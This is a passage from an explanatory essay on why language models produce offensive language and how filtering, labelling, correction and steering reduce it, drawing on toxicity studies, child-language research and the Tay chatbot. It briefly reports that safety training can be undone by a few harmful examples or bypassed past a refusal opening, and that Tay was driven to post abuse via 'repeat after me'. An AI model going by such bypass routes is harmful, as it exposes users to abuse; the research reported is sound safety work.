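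Imagine a forum with 10,000 replies. Of these, 200 answer a hostile post, and half of those contain an insult. The other 9,800 answer ordinary posts, and 1 per cent of those contain one. The overall rate is about 2 per cent. Three models could treat this forum as follows:

| What the model has learned | Probability of an insult after an ordinary post | Probability after a hostile post | Average loss |
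|---|---|---|---|
| Insults almost never happen | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.138 |
| The overall rate | 2% | 2% | 0.097 |
| The rate after each kind of post | 1% | 50% | 0.069 |

The politest model has the highest loss, so further training would make it less polite. The model with the lowest loss has learned how often people insult one another and what tends to precede an insult. Researchers call this distribution matching, and a model learns to write "are" after "the dogs" in the same way.

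Real models only roughly match the frequencies in their training text, and post-training changes their probabilities further. But even a small probability of an insult matters if a model writes many replies. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of containing an insult, the chance of at least one in 25 replies is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent.

### How often base models turn offensive

Gehman and colleagues took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and gave the first halves to five models. Each model wrote 25 continuations for each first half, up to 20 tokens long. The researchers scored the continuations with Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely people are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. They counted a text as toxic if its score was at least 0.5.

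In 25 tries at each opening, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 88 per cent of the toxic openings and 48 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-3, a far larger model, had almost the same results, at 87 and 50 per cent. The repeated tries make these figures higher than the toxicity rate per continuation. If all the harmless openings carried the same risk, an average rate of 2.6 per cent per continuation would be enough to produce GPT-2's result for them. GeekWire reports that the harmless opening "So, I'm starting to think he's full …" regularly led to a toxic ending.

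The toxic language came at least partly from the training text. About 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic by the same measure. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web pages, the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation rose from 48 to 77 per cent.

Models can pick up toxic language from books as well as from the internet. GPT-1 learned from a large collection of books, but when it wrote without a prompt, it produced highly toxic text sooner than the models trained on web pages. Gehman and colleagues suggest that this was because the books contained a lot of toxic language.

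The opening also strongly affected how toxic the text was. The researchers tested CTRL, a model that can write in a chosen style. Without an opening, its Wikipedia-style text was much less toxic than the other models' text. With the test openings, it was nearly as toxic as theirs, at 82 per cent for toxic openings and 44 per cent for harmless ones.

*GLaM* (2021), which describes a later Google model, also reports that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of the openings. Distribution matching predicts this pattern, but *GLaM* suggests that models sometimes follow their prompts too closely. In the human sentences that Gehman and colleagues used, a toxic first half did not make a toxic second half more likely. However, they chose equal numbers of sentences from four levels of toxicity, which could hide such a link, so their sentences can't show how closely a model matches ordinary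 text.

More recent collections of web text still contain toxic pages. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) examined a sample of 3 million pages and classed 4.1 per cent of those from Common Crawl as toxic. The figure was 3.9 per cent for FineWeb and 2.1 per cent for C4, which are both filtered collections. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they include sexual content and illegal activities as well as abuse.

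Even a small percentage of toxic pages can add a lot of text to a model's training data. If 4 per cent of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 came from toxic pages, that would be 600 billion tokens, thousands of times as much language as a 13-year-old has heard.

Perspective's scores are also imperfect. It relies heavily on swear words, so it can miss a politely worded insult. It tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. When Gehman and colleagues judged a sample of GPT-2's writing themselves, they agreed with Perspective 80 per cent of the time.

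Google has also changed the classifier over the years. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored text that models had written earlier and found that the models' ranking changed. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, so researchers will not be able to repeat these tests exactly after that.

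### What post-training leaves behind

Post-training usually discourages offensive answers. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared base models with post-trained versions, which developers often label "Instruct".

| Model | Toxicity after toxic openings | Toxicity after harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.8% | 20.3% |
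| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |

These percentages are probably the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but they can't be, because the base Llama model's figure of 98.8 per cent is higher than the average of its worst scores, which was 0.84 out of 1.

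Whatever the exact measure, post-training helped most after harmless openings. After toxic openings, even the post-trained models often continued in the same tone. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a similar problem in four post-trained Llama and Qwen models. When given prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, the models produced toxic responses 34 to 40 per cent of the time.

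Later training can also undo some of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied post-trained models that developers had trained further to reason step by step. The researchers gave them 1,200 toxic openings and scored the final answers but not the reasoning. The average toxicity score was 17.7 per cent before the extra training, compared with 41.9 per cent for models trained on worked examples of reasoning and 31.4 per cent for models trained by reinforcement learning.

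Even when told to avoid toxic language, the models trained on worked examples scored 40.9 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent before the extra training. This fits Hinton's view that the good behaviour added by post-training is fairly superficial. But most of these tests used fairly small open models and prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, so the percentages don't show how often a large commercial chatbot insults its users.

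### Stereotypes in polite sentences

A sentence can pass on a stereotype without containing a rude word. A learner who keeps hearing sentences like "Get mommy from the kitchen" and "daddy is still at the office" could come to associate women with home and men with work, even if the mother is in the kitchen and the father is at the office.

In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for such stereotypes in more than 65 million words of speech, books, films and television. They used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. A program learns them by predicting a missing word from its neighbours, such as "dog" in "the brown ___ wagged its tail". Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists.

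For each female word, such as "she" or "mommy", the researchers took its average similarity to words about home and subtracted its average similarity to words about work. They did the same for male words, then calculated:

D = (average for female words − average for male words) / standard deviation across all these words

A score of 0 means no stereotype. A positive score means that female words are closer to home, and male words closer to work. The researchers also tested whether female words were closer to the arts than to science, to reading than to maths, and to good things than to bad. The last column of the table combines all four tests.

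| Source | Home and work | All four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children talking to parents | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Parents talking to children | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Children's books | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Children's films and television | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Adults talking to adults | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Adult books | 1.09 | 0.67 |
| Adult films and television | 0.69 | 0.32 |

The children in these recordings were about three years old on average, and their speech already showed the stereotypes. Overall, Charlesworth and colleagues found no significant difference between the language in children's and adult sources. The individual scores are imprecise, though. For example, the 0.69 for children's talk about home and work could be due to chance.

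Parents' speech to children showed no gender stereotype about home and work. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that this is because conversations at home include many remarks such as "mommy needs to work" and "daddy comes home soon", which link women with work and men with home.

Some of the material was old, with the children's books dating from 1820 to 1922 and most of the family conversations from 1970 to 1990. But *What Might Books Be Teaching Young Children About Gender?* found similar patterns in 247 popular modern books for young children, many of which linked girls with reading and boys with maths. A model trained only on modern children's books could therefore still pick up stereotypes.

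Language models reproduce stereotypes when they write. For the 2019 paper *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Emily Sheng and colleagues had GPT-2 and another model complete phrases such as "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as".

People's associations also tend to match those in their language. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) analyzed test results from more than 650,000 people in 39 countries, measuring how quickly they linked men with careers and women with family. The link tended to be stronger among people whose language had the same pattern in its word statistics. This doesn't show that language causes the associations, since a country where few women have careers would probably produce both the associations and the word pattern.

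### What children know about swearing

Small children swear too. For *A Child's Garden of Curses* (Jay and Jay, 2013), observers spent a year writing down the taboo words they heard from children aged 1 to 12 in places such as nurseries, schools and playgrounds. They recorded 13 different expressions from one- and two-year-olds, 51 from three- and four-year-olds, and 42 from five- and six-year-olds.

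Jay and Jay defined taboo language broadly enough to include "stupid", "poophead" and "I hate you", but even the youngest group used some of the strongest common swear words. Older children's choice of words was more like that of adults. The observers didn't record equal numbers of children at each age, so the study can't show how often a typical child swears. Most of the children were also white, middle-class and from New England.

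The number of taboo words grew quickly at the age when children's vocabulary in general grows quickly, and Jay and Jay see both as part of the same process. Children don't need to hear much swearing to pick it up. If one in 10,000 of the words children hear is a swear word, even a child who hears only a million words a year would hear about 100 swear words. Some of them will stand out, such as one her father shouts when he hurts himself.

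Knowing a word, saying it and knowing when it offends are different things. A toddler may repeat a swear word without knowing what it means, while most adults know slurs they would never say. In 2011, IBM researchers added Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary of slang, to the vocabulary of Watson, a computer system that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson gained the words without learning when not to use them, and GeekWire reports that it was soon swearing so much that the researchers had to undo the change.

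Jay and Jay also asked 41 children aged 6 to 12, and 27 parents or other carers, which words from a list were too bad to say at home. Nearly all the adults and children rejected the strongest words, but the children were stricter about mild ones. All the children called "damn" a bad word, compared with 81 per cent of adults. For "stupid", the figures were 88 and 63 per cent, and for "fart" they were 80 and 41 per cent.

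Children therefore seem to learn that certain words are bad before they learn when adults tolerate them. They can also miss a word's second meaning. Only a third of the six- to eight-year-olds thought "balls" was a bad word, compared with about two-thirds of the older children.

Adults do some of this teaching. *The Utility and Ubiquity of Taboo Words* notes that people repeat the prohibitions as they raise children. But the children in the study knew nearly all the words on the list, so the prohibitions had not stopped them from learning the words. A fluent adult also considers the listener, the place and the occasion. Jay and Jay write that researchers know little about how well children understand this or how they learn it.

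Language models can learn something from text alone about when words offend, because the text they are trained to predict includes quarrels, apologies and articles about why a slur is hurtful. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, for example, used a language model to pick out toxic pages. But a base model that can recognise an insult can still write one, because it is trained to predict the insult as well as the angry reply.

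### How children learn beliefs about groups

Experiments with invented groups show how easily ordinary sentences can give children beliefs about other people. In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek read four-year-olds a picture book about people called Zarpies, who differed in sex, race and age. The pictures were the same for all the children, but some heard sentences such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" while others heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs".

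The first sentence is a generic, which makes a claim about a whole kind of person or thing. Children who heard generics were more likely to believe that Zarpies share a deep nature that they are born with. In another experiment, the researchers led parents to believe this, and those parents then used more generics when they talked about Zarpies with their children. Parents could therefore pass on the belief without meaning to.

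Believing that the members of a group have the same nature is different from being prejudiced against them. In 2018, Rhodes and colleagues found that children who had come to believe this about an invented group shared less with its members but did not dislike them more.

Children can also learn to dislike a group from remarks they overhear, even when nobody is trying to teach them. In a 2021 study by Emily Conder and Jonathan Lane, children aged four to nine overheard someone on a video call saying bad things about an invented group. The older children thought worse of the group afterward, and still did two weeks later.

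These experiments used groups that the children knew nothing else about. A child who has a friend in the group, or who hears people disagree with the remark, might react differently.

### The chatbot that learned in public

If models pick up offensive language because they only read, then a model that talks with people should pick up less of it. Microsoft tried something like this in March 2016 with Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Users could talk with Tay on Twitter, and according to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, it used their replies to refine its conversation.

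Microsoft had taken precautions with Tay. The blogger Neville Hobson quotes the company's explanation that Tay's main source was public data that its developers had cleaned and filtered, and that staff including improvisational comedians wrote additional material. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) also describes filters, stress tests and trials with varied groups of users.

Within a day, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune* that these included Holocaust denial and offensive terms for a well-known female game developer. Microsoft took Tay offline, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

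It is unclear how much of this Tay had learned. Many of its worst messages came from users who told it to "repeat after me", and according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it is not publicly known whether this ability was built in or learned. Tay also produced some offensive messages without such a request. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler", which could have come from the users or from Tay's original data.

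Even if Tay was mostly repeating the abuse it posted, that abuse reached it through conversation. The people talking to Tay responded to what it posted, as parents respond to a child, but many of them wanted it to be offensive. An older boy who laughs whenever a four-year-old swears gives her the same kind of encouragement. She usually goes home to someone who objects, but Tay's attackers could keep talking to it until Microsoft switched it off.

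Microsoft's earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, produced less offensive language in China. Some 40 million people were using it by 2016, and Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* mentions reports that its users often told it "I love you". The difference might be due to XiaoIce's users, but the two systems also worked in different languages and under different rules about what people could post online.

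Today's chatbots are harder to corrupt in this way because a conversation doesn't change their weights. A hostile user can still affect the replies within that conversation, as the tests with toxic openings show. If a developer later trained a model on such conversations without checking them, the effect could carry over into conversations with other users.

### Picking up and holding back

The fourth step of the argument from guided learning is that models absorb offensive language because they lack the help that children get. "Absorb" could mean that models learn this language, or that they don't refrain from using it. The lack of help is a poor explanation for why models learn it. A base model learns insults because people write them and the model is trained to match what people write. Children also learn insults, however attentive their parents are, and they can learn stereotypes from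 the parents themselves.

A lack of correction better explains why a base model doesn't hold back offensive language, since pretraining includes nothing like an adult's objections to a child's swearing. The post-trained Llama and Mistral models, whose training usually includes such objections, were much less toxic after harmless openings. The comparison with children is weaker because it isn't clear how much of their restraint comes from being told off and how much from watching other people.

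Fyshe thinks models lack cultural context, which can show a child that a word has hurt someone. But that context also includes the swearing she overhears, picture books in which boys are better at maths, and generalisations about groups of people. Whether it makes her language less offensive depends on what the people around her say and what they object to.

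## What selecting the text and correcting the output each change

Models may use offensive language because nobody chose their text or objected to what they wrote. Developers can make models less offensive by selecting the text before training or correcting the output afterwards. But removing text can also remove things a polite speaker needs to know, and correction tends to leave the offensive language in the model, which can then produce it again.

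### Banning words

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. C4, a collection of web text from April 2019, left out every page that contained any entry from a public list of "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's makers had meant it to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text. The removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

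One of the listed words is "sex", which appears in a lot of respectable writing. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

The list also removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 per cent of those in White-aligned English. These figures are rough, because a program trained on tweets guessed each page's dialect. Part of the difference may come from words that are slurs when outsiders use them but friendly within the group.

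A parent who removed every text containing a word on a list of banned words would take away a biology textbook and leave a politely worded racist pamphlet. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists to filter training text.

### Filtering by score

A classifier gives each page a score, so developers can choose how strictly to filter. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion weights on C4 after removing pages that Perspective scored above a chosen limit for toxicity. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

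| Highest score allowed | Pages kept | No opening | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, but a model trained with the strictest filter, which discarded almost four-fifths of the pages, still often responded to toxic openings with more toxic text.

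Checking the output worked better. For this test, the researchers used the model trained on all of C4 and ran a second classifier on each continuation. If the classifier flagged a continuation as toxic, the model generated another, up to four in all. If all four were flagged, the software used the least toxic one. This cut the rates to 1 per cent with no opening, 5 per cent after harmless openings and 31 per cent after toxic ones. The checking changed which continuation was used but not the model itself.

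The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its average loss rose from 2.37 to 2.66, slightly higher than that of an unfiltered model with less than a third as many weights. Loss rose more on text about actresses than about actors, and more on tweets in African American English than in White-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, it rose most on text about Hispanic Americans. The filter therefore made the model worse at predicting even friendly writing by or about some groups.

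The table probably overstates how often the filtered models were actually offensive, because the classifier's mistakes also affect the measurement. People who read the models' output agreed that filtering made it less toxic. But once the models had improved, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as highly toxic were harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay".

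### Knowing an insult when you see one

A model trained on text containing little abuse is also worse at recognising it. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each on different selections of text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the fewest toxic continuations but were the worst at detecting toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. The models that detected toxicity best were trained on text from which only the least toxic pages had been removed.

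Detecting offensive language matters because developers use models to moderate forums and to judge other models' answers. Polite people also need to recognize offensive words to avoid them.

Toxicity filters also lowered the models' scores on questions unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter removed 39 per cent of the text and lowered the average score by about 3 per cent. Losing so much text may explain some of this drop. But a filter for writing quality removed 54 per cent of the text and still raised the average score slightly, so the effect depends heavily on which text is removed.

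That quality filter kept pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. It made the models better at answering questions but also more likely to write toxic text. In another collection that Longpre and colleagues studied, the books were among the best-written sources and also the most toxic. Leaving them out reduced toxic output more than leaving out any other source, although they made up only 7 per cent of the text.

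### Correcting what the model writes

In 2022 OpenAI reported an early test of correction, in which it post-trained GPT-3 on people's judgements of the model's answers to produce InstructGPT. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for something offensive, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. The training had mainly made the model better at doing what people asked.

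Developers have since trained models to refuse such requests, but the models may still retain the offensive language they learned earlier. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. The model then wrote less toxic text without a prompt, but could still produce toxic text when given one. The researchers wondered whether a model can ever fully forget text it was trained on.

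In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues examined how GPT-2 changed internally after training it to favour harmless texts over toxic ones. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred text more probable than a rejected one. The model became less toxic, but the parts of it that promoted toxic words had hardly changed; it had learned to avoid activating them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that this protection is fragile, because shifting the model's internal activity is enough to override it.

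Newer research on larger models also suggests that correction is often shallow. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments in which further training on as few as ten harmful examples undid a model's safety training. It also cites evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. For example, a model may learn to start with "I'm sorry, but I can't", but if someone gets it past that opening, it can still give a harmful answer.

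Adults also remember the slurs they never say. What stands out about models is how little it can take to remove their restraint.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If correction can't remove a model's knowledge of toxic language, correction might work better when that knowledge is clearer. Li and colleagues tested this by adding toxic text to the pretraining data.

Their explanation starts with how a network stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, so that activity further along the "toxic" direction goes with more toxic text. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some of the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap like this:

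entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| among all other concepts j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The value is 0 if concept i is at right angles to every other concept, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

If "insult" lies only 10 degrees from "medicine", the entanglement is at least 0.98, and pushing the model away from insults pushes it away from medicine almost as hard. At 60 degrees, the side effect on medicine would be about half as strong.

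In a tiny network that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. As it became more common, its entanglement fell towards the level of the others. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model trained on very clean text might similarly entangle toxicity with something harmless.

They then trained models with about a billion weights on 20 billion tokens of C4, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The table compares the toxicity scores, out of 100, of a model trained on C4 alone and one whose training text was 10 per cent 4chan. The scores are averages over 3,000 of the openings that Gehman and colleagues collected.

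| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Further training on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Steering means pushing the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan was much more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but it was the less toxic of the two with every kind of correction.

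Strong steering, however, made the models' predictions worse. It raised the loss of the model with 4chan text from 2.62 to 3.23, and that of the C4 model from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare the models at similar levels of toxicity. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity as medium steering of the C4 model and harmed predictions less, with a loss of 2.65 against 2.72.

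The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In the larger models, Li and colleagues tested how well a simple classifier could separate toxic from harmless statements using the activity of a single attention head. Adding 4chan text raised the classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, although it became very accurate for more of the heads.

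Steering worked best when about 10 per cent of the training text was toxic, and less well with more. Li and colleagues tested small models and expect the best proportion to differ for others. The method works only while the steering is on, so if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can switch the steering off and use the more toxic model.

### Marking the text

A developer can also keep offensive text in the training data and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence in the training text, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. Their models had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights. When the researchers later used a model to generate text, they started it with the "good" marker.

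Putting a "good" or "bad" marker before training text uses the same distribution matching that teaches models to insult people. The model learns that insults follow the "bad" marker and almost never the "good" one. It can still write an insult, but the "good" marker gives it a clear signal not to.

The average toxicity score of the model's unprompted writing fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. The model trained with markers did about as well as an ordinary one on tests of general ability. Filtering out the worst documents also reduced toxicity a good deal, but hurt performance on those tests more.

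Korbak and colleagues also tried something closer to telling a child "don't say that". For a token in a good sentence, the loss was the usual −ln p. For a token in a bad sentence, they used this instead:

loss = −α ln(1 − p)

The loss now grows as the model gives the bad token a higher probability, and α sets the weight of this penalty. Models trained this way were the hardest to provoke into toxic replies, but they became much worse at finishing ordinary passages. One reason may be that the formula penalizes every word in an offensive sentence, though most of them are harmless. In "you are an idiot", it penalizes "you" and "are" along with "idiot".

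Marking worked better when it lasted for all of pretraining. Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50 or 90 per cent of ordinary pretraining and used markers for roughly the rest of training. Neither did as well as the model trained with markers from the beginning. But even that model's replies kept getting more toxic over ten rounds in which the researchers used another language model to search for prompts that would provoke toxic replies.

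### Explaining the text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) went beyond markers and rewrote harmful pages to include explanations. One original page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with almost no comment. In the new version, a child who has seen the picture asks about it, and a parent explains that lynching was a terrible part of the country's history, connected to racism.

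They turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful passages. When the model writes, software can use the tag to drop continuations that seem likely to become harmful.

The researchers added these changes one at a time. They post-trained each model to refuse harmful requests, then trained it a little more on school maths problems. The maths was harmless, but further training like this can weaken the effects of safety training. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

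| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags also added | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material if its training text contains none. The model trained only on children's books in the earlier thought experiment would have the same weakness.

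The test measured whether the models helped with harmful requests, which is different from whether they used rude language. A model could politely explain how to commit fraud, or refuse with an insult. The models were fairly small, with 1.7 billion weights. The new text was written by another language model that had already been through post-training, so part of the improvement may come from the tested models learning its good behaviour.

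Maini and colleagues argue that safety measures work better when they start early. They found that after the maths training, models trained on warning tags from pretraining complied with about 8 per cent of harmful requests, against about 30 per cent for models first trained on the tags in post-training. But models that start earlier are also trained on more of the helpful material. Korbak and colleagues' best model had markers on all 3.3 billion tokens of its text, while the models that started late had them on half that amount or less. Testing whether timing itself matters would require giving two models the same amount of marked text, one at the start of training and the other at the end.

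Other evidence shows at least that post-training doesn't erase the effect of earlier text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models pretrained on different kinds of writing about AI. All the models then received the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Those pretrained on more text about AI systems behaving well still behaved better afterwards than the ordinary models.

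### Raising a model

Maini and colleagues compare their method to childhood. They say children first learn in safe places such as homes and classrooms, and meet subjects like violence and discrimination later, with an adult to explain them. Some children are less sheltered than this. Jay and Jay's observers heard toddlers swearing, which they had evidently picked up before any adult taught them about it.

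In *Presidential Column*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggests looking to parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers for help in giving AI systems goals that fit with ours.

Aydin and colleagues take the comparison furthest, proposing that developers replace "model training" with "model raising", in which the training text reads like the experiences of one person growing up among kind people. They hope that a model raised this way could not easily use its skills against its values, because it would have learned both together. The proposal is untested, but other experiments bear on parts of it.

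| Proposal | Example from Aydin and colleagues | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teach values from the first token | Good values run through all the text | Early markers and moral lessons helped, but those models also got more of them |
| Present facts as experiences with a meaning | Reading about a scientist who faked data, and seeing the harm it did | Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages helped |
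| Put the model in social scenes | A grandfather explains why kindness matters | Written refusals helped, but nobody in these experiments tested family scenes |
| Go from simple to complex | Definitions of honesty first, hard dilemmas later | Ordering did little for grammar, and these experiments didn't test it for values |
| Use one first-person narrator | "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" | None of these experiments tested it |

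The parts that change what the text says about harmful behaviour are the best supported. The most distinctive part, a single "I" who experiences everything, has no direct support yet.

Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to choose the values before training began, and that companies that want to adapt a model to many purposes might find a raised one less flexible. They also acknowledge that rewriting that much text would require existing models, whose own values may be superficial. They think this is safe enough because nobody would be trying to provoke those models during the rewriting. But if models can pass on hidden tendencies, as Hughes reported, the new model might pick up bad ones from the rewritten text even if every page looked fine.

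### What a child brings to it

A deeper objection is that upbringing works on children because of what they are like to begin with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument years before today's language models existed. He used a science-fiction story in which a crew find a lever that lets an alien ship pass through solid objects, move it to their own ship, and find that it still works. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it was attached to.

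In Yudkowsky's view, loving but occasionally strict parents influence children because evolution built children to respond to kindness and scolding. The response can be more complicated than copying. The deaf children in Managua, for example, developed a grammar that nobody around them had. A lizard would not become like a person by going to college. By the same reasoning, an AI system designed only to make paperclips would still have that goal after a happy childhood.

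Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, makes a similar point about models that learn by prediction. Most children play with others because they want to, and they say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry. A model trained to predict what people say would learn to produce those words when people typically say them, such as just before dinner. Even if the model had its own hunger signal, it would learn to ignore it, because the signal wouldn't help it predict what other people say. Byrnes adds that a system can't learn from an environment until somebody decides how events there will change the system.

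This is a strong argument against expecting a model to become kind because people treat it kindly, but a weaker one against the experiments above, which don't rely on the model responding to affection. Pretraining already determines how text changes a model, so training on text with many thoughtful refusals makes the model more likely to write one. Byrnes accepts that a system might come to behave like a child by imitating observations of children, but considers that a different process from having a childhood.

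"Model raising" may work to some extent, but the name is misleading. A girl who makes her grandmother cry usually feels bad, and that feeling affects what she says next time. A model trained on a story about the same quarrel learns to predict that the grandmother will cry. If developers want the model to avoid upsetting people, they have to train it to do so by choosing the text it imitates or which of its answers they reward.

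## How well each learner's language carries over to new cases

The last step of the argument from guided learning is that models generalise worse than children because nobody guides them. "Generalise" can mean at least three things here:

- Using a new word in a known pattern. A child who has just learned "wug" says "two wugs".
- Combining known parts in a new way. Someone who knows "skip" and "backwards" understands "skip backwards".
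- Behaving well in a new situation. A child who has learned not to call her brother stupid doesn't say it to a new classmate either.

A learner can be good at one of these and bad at another, and guidance might help with only some of them.

### New words in known patterns

In 1958, Jean Berko showed children aged four to seven a drawing of a bird-like creature and told them, "This is a wug." She then showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". About three-quarters of the preschoolers and nearly all the first-graders said "wugs". Berko had invented the word, so the children can't have remembered its plural.

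The children had learned only part of the pattern, though. Nine in ten could say "glasses", but only about a third gave "tasses" as the plural of the made-up word "tass". Many apparently knew the word "glasses" without knowing when to add "-es".

Mistakes such as "goed" come from the same ability. Adults don't say "goed", so a child who says it is applying the usual ending to a verb that doesn't take it. Gary Marcus and colleagues reported in 1992 that children typically made this kind of mistake in only about 2.5 per cent of the irregular past tenses they used. Many of the children had said the correct form earlier.

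Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*, gave a similar test to GPT-3.5, one of the models then behind ChatGPT. In English, it had to put 50 invented verbs into the past tense, in sentences such as "They wug all the time. In fact, they ____ just yesterday." People disagree about invented words, so the researchers accepted any of the volunteers' five most common answers. The table compares the model's best result with how often a typical volunteer's answer matched those of the others.

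| Task | GPT-3.5 | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| English past tense | 83% | 88% |
| German plurals | 89% | 88% |
| Tamil past tense | 43% | 44% |

GPT-3.5 did about as well as a person in German, which has eight ways of forming a plural, and slightly worse in English, where adding "-ed" is nearly always acceptable. The Tamil result is weak evidence because only five speakers took part. In Turkish, where each word had a single correct form, the model's best score was 59 per cent.

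Many of GPT-3.5's mistakes were unlike a child's. It gave "blushed" as the past tense of the invented verb "blus" and "fried" as the past tense of "fride". These are correct past tenses of different verbs, whereas a child who says "goed" has the right verb in the wrong form. GPT-3.5 made this kind of mistake most in English and German, the languages for which it had the most training text. Weissweiler and colleagues suspect that a model with a larger vocabulary is more likely to know a real word that resembles the invented one. They tested only this model, which is now several generations old.

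### Rules or resemblance

A child who says "wugs" may be following the rule that you add "-s" to make a plural. Or she may be forming the plural by analogy with similar-sounding words, such as "bug" and "rug", whose plurals are "bugs" and "rugs". Both methods give the same answer for regular patterns, so a model that gets "wugs" right hasn't necessarily learned a rule.

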